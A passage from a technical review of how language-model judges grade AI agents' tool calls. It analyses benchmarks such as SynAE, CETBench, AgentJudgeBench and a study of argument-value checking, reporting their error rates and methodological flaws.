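Exact matching rejects both the near copy and the equivalent solution. A measure of textual similarity would even score the near copy higher, because it shares seven of its eight lines with the reference and the equivalent solution shares none. T1's scores for tool counts and arguments can't distinguish the two because they leave out the only wrong argument. T1's comparison of caches would also miss the mistake unless the agent had saved the filtered lists too.

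SynAE's rules give the right verdict on both the near copy and the equivalent solution, but the judge could easily accept the near copy by mistake. It differs from the reference only in a cache name, and the prompt tells the judge that cache names may differ. To reject it, the judge has to trace each key back to its search without writing down any steps. The judge may also wrongly penalise the equivalent solution for a harmless change of order, because it has a reference to compare against.

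### Other ways to draw the line

A grader can avoid the question of names and order by comparing what the calls did. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a framework that runs seven agent benchmarks in a common set-up, does this for tasks that change an environment. It replays the reference calls from the same starting point and compares the final state with the one the agent left. This handles the two changes to a meeting correctly, because their order matters only if it changes the final state. It would miss the near copy, which only looks things up. Where a benchmark requires it, *UniACE* also scores the final output with fixed rules or a judge.

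Another option is to split the verdict into separate scores. *VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), which tests assistants that take spoken requests, scores the structure of a response, the choice of tools and the argument values separately, whereas SynAE covers all three with a single verdict. *VoiceAgentBench* also requires calls in Python syntax so that code can parse them. With separate scores, a grader can require exact tool names and be tolerant only about argument values, where spelling may reasonably vary.

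The tasks in VoiceAgentBench also show why no general rule about order can work. Some require several independent calls, which can come in any order. Others require a specific order, such as finding the user's location before booking a cab. SynAE's condition that reordering must give the same result covers both cases, but the judge still has to decide whether order matters in a given task.

### Evidence from comparing programs

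Wang and colleagues compared their judge with people only on the validity prompt, so its error rates on the comparison prompt are unknown. The closest evidence comes from research in which models decide whether two computer programs always produce the same output from the same input.

An early test of whether language models can recognise functionally equivalent code gave poor results. In *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024) built a benchmark called SeqCoBench by making a single change to short Python functions. Some changes kept the behaviour, such as renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Others altered it, such as replacing a plus with a minus. The test set had 4,415 pairs of functions, of which 1,860 were equivalent.

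Maveli and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when a model ranks equivalent pairs above the others. Random ranking scores about 42%, the share of equivalent pairs. The best simple measure of text overlap scored 55%. One of the eight open language models scored 71%, and the rest scored between 34% and 51%. Among the harmless changes, renaming was the easiest for the models to accept, and swapping the two sides of a comparison was the hardest.

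These models are now old, and the benchmark is no longer hard for good ones. GPT-o4-mini got 97% right on 500 of the benchmark's pairs in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026).

#### Harmless and harmful versions of the same change

The most relevant experiment is CETBench, by Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*. Like SynAE's prompt, the CETBench prompt requires a one-word answer, yes or no, with no explanation. The benchmark includes harmless and harmful forms of both renaming and reordering. A harmless renaming changes a variable's name everywhere, while a harmful one changes it in only one place. A harmless reordering swaps two independent statements, while a harmful one swaps two statements when one depends on the other. The benchmark has five other kinds of change,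 and each pair of programs gets one to five changes. Oza and colleagues ran the programs on test cases to confirm that the changes were harmless or harmful as intended.

Some pairs start as two copies of the same correct program, so any difference in behaviour comes from the changes. Here, the TPR is the share of harmlessly changed pairs that a model accepts, and the FPR is the share of harmfully changed pairs it accepts.

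| Model | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 98.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 98.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.5% | 7.0% |

All five models accepted most harmless changes, but they differed greatly in how many harmful ones they accepted. The Mistral model, which is from the same family as SynAE's judge and may be the same model, answered yes to nearly everything, so its high TPR is not evidence that it can tell harmful changes from harmless ones.

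Separate tests of each kind of change showed the same pattern. Mistral accepted every consistent renaming but caught only 0.4% of the inconsistent ones. Qwen2.5-Coder accepted every harmless renaming and reordering, and caught 20% of the harmful renamings and about 26% of the harmful reorderings. Harmful renamings were relatively easy for GPT-4o to catch. When Oza and colleagues excluded renaming, the share of harmful changes GPT-4o caught in the same programs fell from 81% to 75.5%.

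CETBench also contains pairs of correct programs that different people wrote for the same problem. The more recent models were too strict on these pairs. After harmless changes to the programs, GPT-5.1 accepted only 55% of the pairs, compared with 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for Mistral. GPT-5.1 did about as badly on the original pairs, so the changes don't explain its low score. A judge that is good at spotting a wrong variable may therefore still reject a correct solution that solves the problem differently.

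Oza and colleagues tried two prompt changes to help the models, with disappointing results. When they let GPT-4o reason before its verdict, it caught 65.5% of the harmful changes to identical programs, down from 81%. They read 50 of the cases that it got wrong only when reasoning, and found that for harmful changes the reasoning often missed the altered detail. They also listed all seven kinds of change in the prompt, with harmless and harmful examples. This made GPT-4o worse and didn't help Qwen. Mistral rejected more of the pairs that differed, but also more of the equivalent ones. The results with the list cast some doubt on SynAE's approach of listing the permitted differences, although SynAE's list is much shorter.

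Fine-tuning on a mixture of changed and unchanged pairs worked better. Mistral then caught 77% of the harmful changes to identical programs, up from 0.2%, but its TPR fell from 98% to 87.5%.

#### Programs that different people wrote

Sun and colleagues tested models on programming competition submissions in C++, Java and Python. For each problem and language, they drew two correct solutions and one incorrect one. They counted the two correct solutions as equivalent to each other but not to the incorrect one. The models again had to answer yes or no, but they also saw a description of the problem.

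GPT-o4-mini accepted 80% to 84% of the equivalent pairs in the same language and rejected 83% to 93% of the non-equivalent ones. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 accepted nearly all the equivalent pairs and 97% to 98% of the non-equivalent ones. Because it nearly always answered "yes", it got about 50% right on test sets with equal numbers of both, about the same as guessing.

Sun and colleagues also used two sets of Python pairs from an older benchmark, EquiBench. GPT-o4-mini did better on pairs made by renaming variables (91% right) than on pairs that people had written independently (82%). Across languages, harder problems made it more likely to accept programs that were not equivalent. It also gave different verdicts on the same pair from one run to the next.

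#### How far the results apply to tool calls

Comparing tool calls should usually be easier than comparing programs. A plan in T1 is often a short series of calls with descriptive names, whereas several of the failures that Sun and colleagues analysed involved loops and branches. An agent's mistakes may also be more obvious than a single altered variable. Mistral rejected 90% of the CETBench pairs that solved different problems, so it can detect large differences.

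Tool calls are harder to judge in one respect, because the judge can't see the tool's code, whereas a program in these benchmarks contains everything that determines its output. Even a judge that reads programs well can't use that skill to find out whether a search accepts "OR" or whether two calls change the same record.

Under SynAE's comparison prompts, Mistral rejected about 70% of some agents' work, so its tendency to accept doesn't fully apply there. It could still accept most near copies, as it did with programs, and SynAE's scores wouldn't show it.

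### From verdicts to task difficulty

SynAE turns the verdicts into two measures. An agent's success rate s is the share of tasks on which the judge says yes. Task Difficulty Difference (TDD) is the average absolute difference between the success rates on real and synthetic data, taken over h agents:

TDD = (1/h) × Σ |s_real − s_synthetic|

Ranking Divergence (RD) is the Spearman correlation between the agents' rankings on the two datasets. Despite its name, a higher RD is better, and an RD of 1 means the agents rank in the same order on both.

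If the judge's TPR and FPR were the same for every agent and dataset, it would shrink the TDD, as it shrinks any gap between pass rates, but would not change the ranking. If the judge is more lenient towards one agent's style, it can change the ranking too.

A faulty reference can also make a task look harder than it is, because the judge rejects correct work, which raises the TDD.

One result for BFCL suggests that the measure has other problems. Wang and colleagues included a run of Blank Filling with no words hidden. By all their measures of instructions and tool calls, the result was identical to the original data, yet the TDD was 0.146, meaning that success rates differed by an average of 14.6 points. Randomness in the agents or the judge is an unlikely cause, since the variation they report for agents on T1 is only about one point. They don't explain the result, and it makes the values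 of 0.150 to 0.250 for BFCL data with hidden words hard to interpret.

### An agent that never fails

Wang and colleagues illustrate the two measures with the scores of three agents on T1 and on two synthetic versions of it. NVIDIA's NeMo produced both versions with the Nemotron model, one at a low temperature and the other at a higher one, which makes the generated text more random.

| Dataset | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | TDD | RD |
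|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real T1 | 100% | 63.6% | 96.0% | – | – |
| Nemotron, temperature 0.1 | 100% | 56.4% | 64.4% | 0.129 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron, temperature 0.5 | 100% | 32.0% | 29.7% | 0.326 | 0.5 |

The TDD values follow from the scores, though the main results give a slightly different value, 0.323, for the last row. The list doesn't identify the agents or show whether the scores are for tool calls or final outputs. The experiments used three small models: Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 4 billion and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

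Agent 1's perfect score means that the judge accepted every item in the three datasets. Either Agent 1 made no mistakes, or the judge accepted every mistake the agent made.

If the scores are for tool calls, a flawless agent would be surprising. In *T1*, Llama 3.1 8B, the largest of the three models, scored 33% for tool calls on the attraction tasks, and its cache matched the reference in 44% of cases. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored only 79% on both. The tests in *T1* were stricter and used other samples, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large.

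Several features of SynAE could have made a perfect score easier:

- For its other synthetic datasets, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the reference calls. If it did so for the NeMo data too, then the Llama agent was competing against its own work. That wouldn't explain the score on the real data, where people wrote the reference calls.
- The real reference calls are very similar to one another. SynAE's diversity measure, the Vendi score, can be as high as 225 for this dataset, but it is 2.9 for the tool calls. An agent that always follows the usual plan might do well.
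- The agent sees earlier calls and results in the conversation. If these come from the reference, it can copy much of what it needs.

Something in the form of Agent 1's answers may also have led the judge to output yes regardless of content. To test this, one could pair each answer with the reference for a different task. If the judge still accepted the answers, the perfect score would not be evidence of the agent's ability. Running the tool calls with T1's working tools would show whether they are correct without using a judge.

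Whatever the cause, Agent 1's results don't show any differences in difficulty. It adds zero to every TDD, so the averages depend on the other two agents. Without it, the TDD values would be 0.193 and 0.489 instead of 0.129 and 0.326. Agent 1 also always ranks first, which leaves only two possible orders for the others. Barring ties, RD can therefore only be 1.0 or 0.5, and these are the only values in the T1 results.

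In the last row, RD falls to 0.5 because Agent 2 overtakes Agent 3 by 2.3 points, or about five tasks if the dataset has 225 samples like the original. A different selection of tasks could easily reverse that order. The fall in Agent 3's score from 96% to 30% is much too large to be chance. Faulty references can hardly explain all of it either, since SynAE's validity check passed at least 76% of the outputs in the Nemotron data. The synthetic tasks may have been harder for this agent, or the judge may have treated its answers differently on the two datasets. Yes/no verdicts alone can't distinguish these explanations.

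## AgentJudgeBench: the same judges with and without a reference

In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) at ServiceNow, a business software company, tested the judges themselves. They had six judges grade the same tool calls twice, once with the expected calls in view and once without, and compared every grade with one computed by code.

Earlier work usually gave a single agreement figure for its judge. *ToolLLM* (2023), which introduced the ToolBench data, reports that a ChatGPT judge agreed with people on 87.1% of pass verdicts. An agent could pass without solving the task, by giving up after its tools had returned nothing useful. GPT-3.5, the model family behind that judge, scored lower in re-tests on ToolBench. It agreed with people 73.9% of the time in *AnyTool* (2024) and was right on 68% of 50 answers in *StableToolBench* (2024). GPT-4 models scored 96.5% and 74% in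 the same two papers, so these figures depend heavily on the sample. Single figures remain common. *ToolTurns* (2026), for example, gives a kappa of 0.68 for its judge of task success.

### The test set

AgentJudgeBench has 3,808 synthetic records from 15 business domains. Each contains a request, the definitions of 8 to 19 tools, and a reference of 2 to 5 calls. The calls depend on one another in one of six patterns. In linear records, each call follows the previous one. Fan-out records have one call that feeds several others, fan-in records have several calls that feed one, and diamond records have a path that splits and rejoins. Optional enrichment records add a call that may supply extra information, and loop-like records repeat a step.

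Every request comes in an easy, a medium and a hard version. The harder versions are vaguer, but the reference stays the same. Three language models checked the rewording on 198 records. In 93.9% of the records, all three agreed that the hard version was harder than the medium one, but in only 58.1% they all agreed that the medium version was harder than the easy one. In 76.8%, they all agreed that the hard version still required the tool calls in the reference, so some hard requests may have the wrong reference.

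Five generator models wrote calls for these requests: SmolLM3 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4. Verma and colleagues didn't run the calls, but they dropped outputs that code couldn't parse, which left 53,608 sets of calls. Six judges evaluated each set with and without the reference, for 321,648 evaluations in each condition. The judges received the request, the tool definitions and the calls, so unlike SynAE's judge, they could recognise an invented tool name.

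### Four scores computed by code

The code compares the agent's calls with the reference and gives four scores between 0 and 1.

tool selection = max(0, 1 − (missing tools + extra tools) / expected tools)

parameter structure = average mark of the agent's calls

sequence accuracy = positions with the expected tool name / expected calls

query coverage = expected tools that the agent called / expected tools

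For parameter structure, a call gets 1 if its argument names are exactly the expected ones and 0.5 if it has all of them plus others. It gets 0 if an expected name is missing or the tool isn't in the reference.

In one hard record, a user asks whether a purchase of $184.73 at 9:45 a.m. is unusual. The reference has three calls, which check the time of the purchase, check the amount, and combine the two results into an overall score. The first two calls don't depend on each other. Llama 3.3 70B checked the amount first and the time second. The table compares its plan with an invented one that checks the amount, calls the irrelevant tool `detect_device_or_location_shift`, and then computes the combined score without checking the time.

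| Score | Order swapped | Time check missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tool selection | 1 | 1 − (1 + 1)/3 = 0.33 |
| Parameter structure | 1 | (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67 |
| Sequence accuracy | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Query coverage | 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

The swapped plan is equivalent to the reference under the graph test for reordering. But it scores as low on sequence as a plan with a missing step, because the code compares the lists position by position.

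The code also ignores argument values. The faulty near copy in the Portland example fetches the wrong cache, but it would get full marks on all four scores because its tools, argument names and order match the reference. The prompts tell the judges to ignore values too, so AgentJudgeBench tests whether judges can assess the structure of a plan, not whether they notice that a plan would return the wrong result.

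### Alignment is agreement with the code

Each judge gives its own mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of the four scores. Verma and colleagues then compute

match = 1 − |code's score − judge's mark|

and average the matches over the four scores and all records. They call the result alignment and express it as a percentage.

QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, gave the swapped plan a score of 1 on everything. Its matches were 1, 1, 0.33 and 1, for an alignment of 83.3%. It lost a sixth of the available credit because it accepted a valid plan, so a high alignment score doesn't necessarily mean that a judge agrees with people.

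The generators' scores are another sign that the code scores some good work too low. GPT-5.4 came last on easy requests with an average of 82.0%, behind Llama 3.1 8B at 89.3% and even SmolLM3 3B at 83.5%. Dropping unparseable outputs raises SmolLM3's average, since it had the most of them. GPT-5.4 probably often chose a reasonable plan that differed from the reference, because it is unlikely to be worse at simple tool calls than a model with 8 billion parameters.

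A judge could also reach high alignment by giving 1 to everything. Its alignment would equal the generators' average score, which is 88.9% on easy requests and 75.5% on hard ones. Both are well above the 50% that Verma and colleagues give as the expected alignment of an independent judge.

### Harder requests

All six judges became less aligned as requests got harder, whichever model had written the calls. Averaged over generators and judges, alignment fell by 8.0 points from easy to hard with the reference and by 11.9 points without it. A judge that gave 1 to everything would have lost 13.5 points, because the generators made more mistakes on hard requests. The steeper fall without a reference is what one would expect if the judges let most of those mistakes pass.

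Verma and colleagues report that on hard requests without a reference, all six judges score between 77% and 82%, regardless of size. They interpret this as a ceiling set mainly by the difficulty of the task. Averaged over the five generators, the judges' scores are close together, from 77.9% to 79.7%. But the scores differ much more between generators, and those for two of the five fall outside that 77% to 82% range.

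| Generator (hard requests) | Judge that always gives 1 | Six judges, no reference | Six judges, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5% | 84.3% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.0% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 77.2% | 81.4% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.5% | 70.6% | 76.2% |

On Llama 3.3 70B's calls, the judges did no better than a judge that always gives 1. They did better than that on the other generators' calls, but their alignment was highest for generators that scored well, as it would be if the judges usually gave 1. Such a tendency would explain the convergence at least as well as a limit on what models can judge. A reference helped most with the two smallest generators, whose calls contained the most errors.

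The judges also agreed with one another more often without a reference (92.6% of marks) than with one (79.1%). Verma and colleagues attribute this to the prompt pushing every judge towards the same mark, rather than to real consensus. Averaging the six judges gave 79.5%, no better than the best single judge, so a panel would not have solved the problem.

### The default mark

Both prompts tell the judge to start from a score of 1.0 and deduct only for a clear structural violation. To test the effect of this default, Verma and colleagues changed it to 0.5 in the prompt without a reference. On hard requests, alignment rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points for the three strongest generators, by 4.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 5.6 points for SmolLM3 3B. The default of 1.0 evidently led judges to accept bad calls, which matters most when a generator makes many of them.

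When Qwen3 32B judged Llama 3.3 70B with a reference, a prompt that defines each score and describes the marks gave 4.8 to 6.5 points more alignment than a short free-form prompt. The default of 1.0 may also account for part of this gain, because the free-form prompt lacked it and a generous default helps a judge when the generator is usually right. When QwQ-32B judged SmolLM3 3B, which is wrong more often, the detailed prompt led by 3.9 points on easy requests and trailed by 0.8 on hard ones.

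### What the reference changed

Giving the judge the reference lowered alignment by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but raised it for QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. The two decreases and the figures in the table are averages over the calls of the four open generators.

| Judge | All scores, with reference | All scores, without | Sequence, with reference | Sequence, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
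| QwQ-32B | 89.1% | 85.6% | 84.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.6% | 85.6% | 82.9% | 79.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.8% | 85.6% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.9% | 86.4% | 72.3% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.6% | 84.8% | 86.4% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 86.1% | 64.2% | 80.4% |

The loss for GPT-5.4 comes from the easier requests, where a score of 1 is nearly always right. On hard requests, the reference improved GPT-5.4's alignment for four of the five generators.

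A judge can lose alignment by marking too high or too low, and the published averages show that Gemini often marked too low. On the easy requests that Llama 3.3 70B answered, Gemini's alignment with the reference was 90.5%, so its marks differed from the code's by 9.5 points on average. The code's scores averaged 96.1%. Since no mark can exceed 100%, marks above the code's can explain at most 3.9 of the 9.5 points, and at least 5.6 must come from marks below the code's. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation attributes at least 4.7 points to marks below the code's. *From Text to Voice* (2026) is consistent with this pattern, as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave all three voice models under test lower scores when they could see the expected call.

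### Do judges penalise a different order?

Most of the loss is in sequence accuracy, where Gemini dropped from 80.4% to 64.2%. Verma and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 and Gemini penalise equivalent calls when their order differs from the reference. If so, an equivalence check would produce false negatives even when the prompt permits reordering.

The alignment figures don't support this conclusion, because the code penalises a different order too. If a judge gives the swapped plan in the purchase example 0.5 for sequence instead of 1, its mark is closer to the code's 0.33, and its alignment on the record rises from 83.3% to 95.8%. Penalising harmless swaps would usually have improved Gemini's alignment, so something else must have lowered it. Gemini probably took marks off plans whose tool names were all in the expected positions. It may have penalised placeholder arguments, although the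 prompt forbids that, or extra calls at the end, which the sequence score ignores.

The three case studies also don't show a judge penalising a different order. Verma and colleagues drew them from 1,322 hard records on which Gemini, when shown the reference, gave a higher mark than the code did, so they could only show leniency.

- A user asks for the growth rate of bacteria in a cheese, a safe storage temperature and the shelf life at that temperature. The agent never calls the shelf-life tool. Gemini gave the sequence 1 with the reference and 0.5 without, though without it Gemini complained about a repeated call and not the missing one.
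- A user asks whether a cloud budget will run out. One of the agent's two calls needs a predicted trend that no earlier call supplies. Gemini noticed this only without the reference.
- A user asks whether a power grid is overloaded. The agent calls both expected tools and one more. Gemini gave full marks for coverage with the reference and 0.5 without.

The cheese and cloud cases suggest that a reference can distract a judge from checking the plan itself. The grid case is doubtful because Verma and colleagues attribute the code's coverage score of 0.67 to the extra call, but their formula ignores extra calls and yields 1, the same as Gemini's mark. The sequence score of 0.33 in the cloud case is also puzzling, because they describe a reference of two calls, for which the formula can only give 0, 0.5 or 1.

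The only published record with a harmless swap is the purchase example, where QwQ-32B accepted the reordered calls both with and without the reference. QwQ-32B isn't one of the two judges in question, and a single record is weak evidence. One could test the claim by swapping independent calls in plans that match the reference and counting how often each judge lowers its mark.

### A deliberately wrong reference

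Verma and colleagues also gave Gemini and QwQ-32B a reference from a different record with the same dependency pattern. Both judges graded Llama 3.3 70B's calls.

| Judge and difficulty | Right reference | No reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, easy | 90.7% | 95.7% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, medium | 86.4% | 92.1% | 86.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hard | 78.9% | 84.6% | 78.9% |
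| QwQ-32B, easy | 96.6% | 95.6% | 95.5% |
| QwQ-32B, medium | 92.3% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| QwQ-32B, hard | 84.6% | 84.4% | 84.6% |

QwQ-32B did about as well with the wrong reference as with none, so it seems to have detected the mismatch and ignored the reference. Gemini did about as well with the wrong reference as with the right one. Verma and colleagues infer that Gemini anchors to a reference regardless of its content.

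"Anchoring" is a misleading word for this, because Gemini seems to have made little use of what the reference contained, and something else about the prompt made it stricter. A reference from another record almost certainly names different tools. If Gemini had compared the calls with it, it would have rejected most of the correct ones, and its alignment would have fallen sharply. Instead, its alignment on easy requests was higher than with the right reference.

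The loss may come from the prompts' wording. The prompt with a reference asks whether the required tools are present, while the prompt without one tells the judge to accept any tool that plausibly helps. Running the first prompt without its reference would show whether the wording or the missing reference causes the loss.

The figures for the right reference are also inconsistent with the main results. For the same judge, generator and hard requests, the main results give QwQ-32B 87.5% instead of 84.6%, and Gemini 82.2% instead of 78.9%. If 87.5% is correct, the right reference helped QwQ-32B by about three points.

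Judges in other experiments reacted differently to a wrong reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers to factual questions and told judges to grade by the replacements. GPT-4o often graded by its own knowledge instead, and its accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points. In *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), judges that checked single arguments of tool calls followed a swapped reference on two benchmarks. A judge may have learned the answer to a science question, but it probably has no strong prior about the right value of an argument.

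### Half marks and the binary scale

When two judges disagreed, at least one had usually given a half mark. This was true of 95% of disagreements between QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, the pair that agreed most, and 97% of those between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B, the pair that agreed least. The judges differed on what counted as a minor fault rather than no fault, but they rarely contradicted each other outright.

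Verma and colleagues then converted the marks to a binary scale, turning each 0.5 into 0 if the code's score was below 0.5 and into 1 otherwise. GPT-OSS-20B's alignment rose from 84.0% to 97.0%, and GPT-5.4's from 84.8% to 96.6%. QwQ-32B, which gave fewer half marks, rose from 87.6% to 94.7%. The new ranking of the judges barely correlated with the old one (0.03).

Verma and colleagues acknowledge that these gains are an artefact of the conversion, which uses the code's score to decide whether each 0.5 counts as 0 or 1. A judge that gave 0.5 to everything would get a perfect result. The experiment doesn't show how the judges would have done if they could answer only 0 or 1, and it doesn't support the paper's recommendation of GPT-OSS-20B for pass/fail grading.

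A fixed rule for half marks avoids this problem, but the choice of rule can greatly change how often judges agree. In the published counts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B gave the same mark 70% of the time. They agree 97% of the time if every half mark becomes "yes", but only 73% if every half mark becomes "no", as SynAE's rule requires. Agreement is lower under the strict rule because these two judges mostly disagree about whether to give a full mark or a half mark.

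### Switching reasoning off

QwQ-32B normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. Verma and colleagues switched this off and repeated the grading for the four open generators at each difficulty, with and without the reference. In 24 comparisons, alignment changed by at most 0.3 points.

These judges still had to write a one-sentence justification for each of the four scores, so they weren't verdict-only, and the result doesn't show that a ban on reasoning does no harm. The required format puts each justification after its score, so it couldn't help with that score, but it could influence the next one.

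The task also required little reasoning. The judge had to compare names, check for a sensible order and give 1 when in doubt. It didn't have to do arithmetic, which the poster problem requires, or trace a cache key back to its search. Experiments with judges that may output only a verdict are better evidence of how much the ban harms judging.

### The human check

Verma and colleagues tested the code's scores against human judgement on 120 hard records, most chosen because at least one score was below 1. People agreed with 445 of the 480 scores, or 92.7%. Agreement was lowest for parameter structure, at 82.5%, mainly because the code penalized extra arguments that the tool allows.

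Agreement on sequence accuracy was 97.5%, which is surprisingly high for a score that penalises harmless swaps. Such swaps may have been rare in the sample. The annotators also saw the code's score before they agreed or disagreed with it, which may have swayed them. Only one person checked each record, so we can't tell how often two people would have agreed.

Verma and colleagues then replaced the 35 disputed scores with the human ones and recalculated how well each judge aligned when given the reference. GPT-OSS-120B came first with 79.4%, and Gemini last with 68.0%. All six judges aligned less with the human scores than with the code's, by 2.8 to 10.2 points.

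Some of these differences are too large for the method described. Changing 35 of 480 scores can move the average by at most 7.3 points, even if every change goes from 0 to 1. The averages for four of the six judges moved by more than that. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the figures are a weak basis for choosing GPT-OSS-120B as the judge closest to human judgment.

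## Correct arguments that judges reject

AgentJudgeBench tests whether judges can assess the structure of a plan, but a plan with a perfect structure can still contain wrong argument values, such as the wrong car in a booking. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues tested whether judges can check these values. They found that judges accept a correct value much less often when their input doesn't state it, for instance because the value is a default or comes from a part of a tool result that the judges don't see.

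### One argument at a time

The judge receives the user's request, recent tool calls and their results, the description of a function and one of its parameters, and a proposed value. It must answer the question, "Is this the correct value for this parameter, given the question?" It has no expected call to compare with, so this is a validity check on a single argument.

Five of the seven judges are open language models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.8-27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. For these, Ma and colleagues switched reasoning off and computed a score from the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer:

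score = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

The other two judges, CLM and Jev, return a probability and never write text.

A judge that outputs the more likely of the two words answers yes whenever its score is above 0.5. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which uses the same formula, describes a yes/no verdict as a "thresholded, one-bit degradation" of the score. Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes", so the verdict can be worked out from the score but omits how far the score was from 0.5.

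### The test calls

The first benchmark, FC-RewardBench, comes from *ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025). It pairs the correct call for each of 1,500 single requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard with a wrong call that a model produced. The wrong call has an incorrect value in 650 cases, the wrong function name in 403 and the wrong number of functions in 245.

Agarwal and colleagues tested six language models as judges on these pairs, and all six picked the correct call more than 80% of the time. But the judges were given both calls side by side and wrote a short explanation before choosing. A judge that chooses between two calls doesn't have to decide whether either is good enough, so these results don't show how often it would reject a correct call presented alone. Ma and colleagues split 630 of the pairs with incorrect values into single arguments, 1,719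 correct and 769 wrong.

The second benchmark, *ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025), has longer tasks. It contains 1,000 travel-booking tasks that use 43 functions from Booking.com and take about five calls each. Many arguments are IDs that the agent has to copy from earlier results. Ma and colleagues added wrong calls from recorded runs of 30 models, which gave 1,639 correct and 999 wrong values.

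The third, FinTrace, consists of financial queries, with 7,428 correct and 2,796 wrong values. Ma and colleagues made its wrong values by rule, for example by shifting a year or swapping one company's stock symbol for another's.

On the two multi-step benchmarks, the judge receives only the last few steps and the first 1,000 characters of each tool result. Ma and colleagues shortened the history because deployed agents do the same to save space. FC-RewardBench has no earlier steps to shorten.

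### Five ways to be right

Ma and colleagues sort values by origin, which they call a derivation path. Code compares each value with the history and the function description, then assigns the first path in this table that fits.

| Path | Where the value comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | The request, calls or results that the judge sees | A city the user names |
| History-only | Earlier text that the judge doesn't see | An ID from the end of a long search result |
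| Format | Earlier text, after a change of format | A date written another way |
| Default | The default in the function description | Image quality "high", when the user didn't mention quality |
| No source | No match under the rules above | 17:00 for "5 in the afternoon" |

The last path includes invented values, but also correct ones that take some inference.

In one booking task, a user wants to rent a car at Perth Airport, and the agent asks for details of the vehicle with ID 657356933. The ID is correct, but it appears only in the history, first at character 2,946 of a search result, well past the point where the result is cut off. CLM gave it a score of 0.40, Jev 0.41 and Qwen3-8B 0.00.

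### The derivation gap

To compare the paths, Ma and colleagues set a threshold for each judge and benchmark, at which the judge accepts 80% of all correct values. If A(p) is the share of correct values on path p that score above this threshold, the derivation gap is

gap(p) = A(visible) − A(p)

On FC-RewardBench, for example, Qwen3.8-27B accepted 86.57% of the correct visible values but only 50.54% of the correct defaults, a gap of 36.03 points. The table gives the gap for the main path on each benchmark.

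| Judge | Defaults (FC-RewardBench) | History-only (ComplexFuncBench) | No source (FinTrace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 31.93 | 66.63 | 28.28 |
| Jev | 20.26 | 59.39 | 27.47 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.26 | 76.81 | 23.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.40 | 74.87 | 25.72 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.03 | 57.08 | 31.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.00 | 55.97 | 23.54 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.51 | 80.54 | 32.47 |

Mistral-7B has the largest gap in every column. Its gap of 80.54 points means it accepted at most 19.46% of correct history-only values, even if it accepted every visible one. These low scores also affect whole calls if each call is given the lowest score among its arguments. In 94.62% of correct ComplexFuncBench calls with both visible and non-visible values, Mistral gave its lowest score to a value that was not visible, compared with 48.77% expected by chance.

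The gap may not carry over to SynAE's Mistral judge, because Wang and colleagues ask it for one verdict on a whole sequence and don't show it tool results or function descriptions. T1's plans also refer to earlier results by name, so they probably contain fewer copied IDs.

A large gap is compatible with the Mistral model answering yes to nearly every pair of programs in CETBench. The gap compares one kind of correct value with another at a specially chosen threshold, so a judge whose scores were all above 0.5 would answer yes to everything and could still have a large gap.

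On FC-RewardBench and ComplexFuncBench, values the judge can't see are correct about as often as visible ones, so their accuracy gives the judge no reason to distrust them more. On FC-RewardBench, 77% of the default values are correct, compared with 75% of the visible ones. On ComplexFuncBench, 83% of the history-only values are correct, compared with 82% of the visible ones. On FinTrace, only 45% of the no-source values are correct, compared with 97.5% of the visible ones, so some of the judge's extra caution there may be justified.

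Larger models didn't reliably have smaller gaps. Qwen3.8-27B did better than Qwen3-8B on history-only values but worse on defaults and on values with no source. Ma and colleagues tested no frontier language models. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), Jev was within three points of GPT-6 when the verdict could be read directly from the text, but 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles. A frontier judge might therefore do better on values that require some inference, but it couldn't check an ID that its input doesn't contain.

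### Why the threshold matters

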